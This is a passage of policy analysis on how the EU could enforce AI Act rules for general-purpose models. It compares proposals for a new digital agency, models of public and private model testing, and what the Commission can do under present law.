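Two recent proposals would give a new agency the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. According to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026), one comes from Zenner, who heads the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and Koomen, an independent analyst. They want to turn an existing body that manages EU funding programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) suggests an EU agency above a set of national digital regulators, whose heads would take part in important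 decisions. CERRE is a think tank whose members include companies that such an agency would supervise.

Both proposals draw on financial supervision rather than medicines or aviation. The European Central Bank supervises large banks through joint teams of its own staff and national officials, each of which follows one bank continuously. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will work in a similar way. A standing team would suit AI models that change every few weeks because it would hear about updates as they happened, but it would use scarce specialists poorly. If 14 developers each had a team with one expert on biological weapons, the system would need 14 experts, while a lead institute could test all the developers' models with the same four people. Joint teams could follow the companies and call on lead institutes for the tests.

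Zenner and Koomen assume ten staff per company, a ratio taken from AMLA, which gives 140 people for general-purpose models and data processing. Bruegel expects only about half of AMLA's staff to do direct supervision. Halving the estimate to 70 would still leave it well above the present size of the AI Office's safety unit, but a ratio designed for banks is a poor guide to how many people it takes to test a model.

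Bruegel rejects an independent agency for the AI Act for now, though it supports one for the EU's law on online platforms. Its main reason is that the rules on AI are still changing, and the Commission would lose expertise it needs to revise them. Zenner and Koomen reply that the rules will have settled by the next budget period, but an amendment in July 2026 makes that hard to predict. Bruegel's objection is much weaker against a shared testing body that leaves decisions with the Commission than against moving those decisions to an agency, since evaluators can report what they learn to the people who write the rules.

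Researchers also disagree about whether governments should do the testing. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies do more of the work when the possible harm is great, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive or the companies' claims are expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, gather evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise the auditors. Stein and colleagues would therefore give public bodies the tests that need access to a model's internals, and give private evaluators most of the tests that need only its answers. In the invented case, public bodies would probably test for CBRN harm, loss of control and cyber offence, while a private laboratory could do some of the testing for manipulation. The study describes who does what in each industry and does not measure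 which systems work best, so it supports this division only indirectly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would leave most of the work to private auditors under public supervision, which best fits the design with accredited laboratories. It argues that governments would struggle to keep up with fast-changing systems that require deep specialist knowledge, and that private auditing prevents one institution from having too much power over AI. The concern about concentrated power is legitimate, but dividing the work among national institutes would also address it, without making evaluators depend on developers for their income.

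### What present law allows

The Commission could organise most of the testing described here without waiting for legislators. The table separates what the Commission could do now from what would need a new law or an amendment.

| Change | Possible under present rules? |
|---|---|
| The AI Office repeats selected developer tests | Yes, in an Article 92 evaluation or by agreement |
| National institutes test under contract, with one lead for each risk | Yes, as independent experts that the Commission appoints |
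| The home country's institute may not lead | Yes, as a criterion in the call for experts |
| Developers' promises become binding | Yes |
| Evaluators follow a common method | Yes, as guidance or a contract term |
| Every new model gets a full evaluation before release | Only if developers agree |
| A developer needs approval before release | No |
| Developers pay fees for evaluation | No |
| National institutes get their own right of access to models | No |
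| An independent agency takes the decisions | No |

Article 92 is the main obstacle to regular evaluations before release, because the Commission would have to justify each one under the article's two purposes. A standing list of institutes would let the Commission act quickly when it had grounds. For routine tests, the AI Office could ask developers to accept the lead institutes as the outside evaluators that the Code of Practice already requires. Developers could still choose other evaluators, but choosing a lead institute could spare them a separate set of tests later.

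A new agency would need a founding law as well as amendments to the AI Act. Zenner and Koomen think the EU could do this without changing its treaties, and so does CERRE. CERRE cites a recent judgment about Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, in which the Court of Justice kept the Meroni distinction between precisely defined powers and broad discretion. The Commission would therefore probably still have to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers.

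The AI Act requires the Commission to review the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and to consider by August 2029 whether the EU needs an agency to enforce the Act. Ministers from 13 countries discussed a single digital regulator in October 2025, but governments have generally been more reluctant than Parliament to create one. AMLA is due to become fully operational about four years after its founding, so an AI agency created immediately after the 2029 review would probably not be fully operational before 2033.
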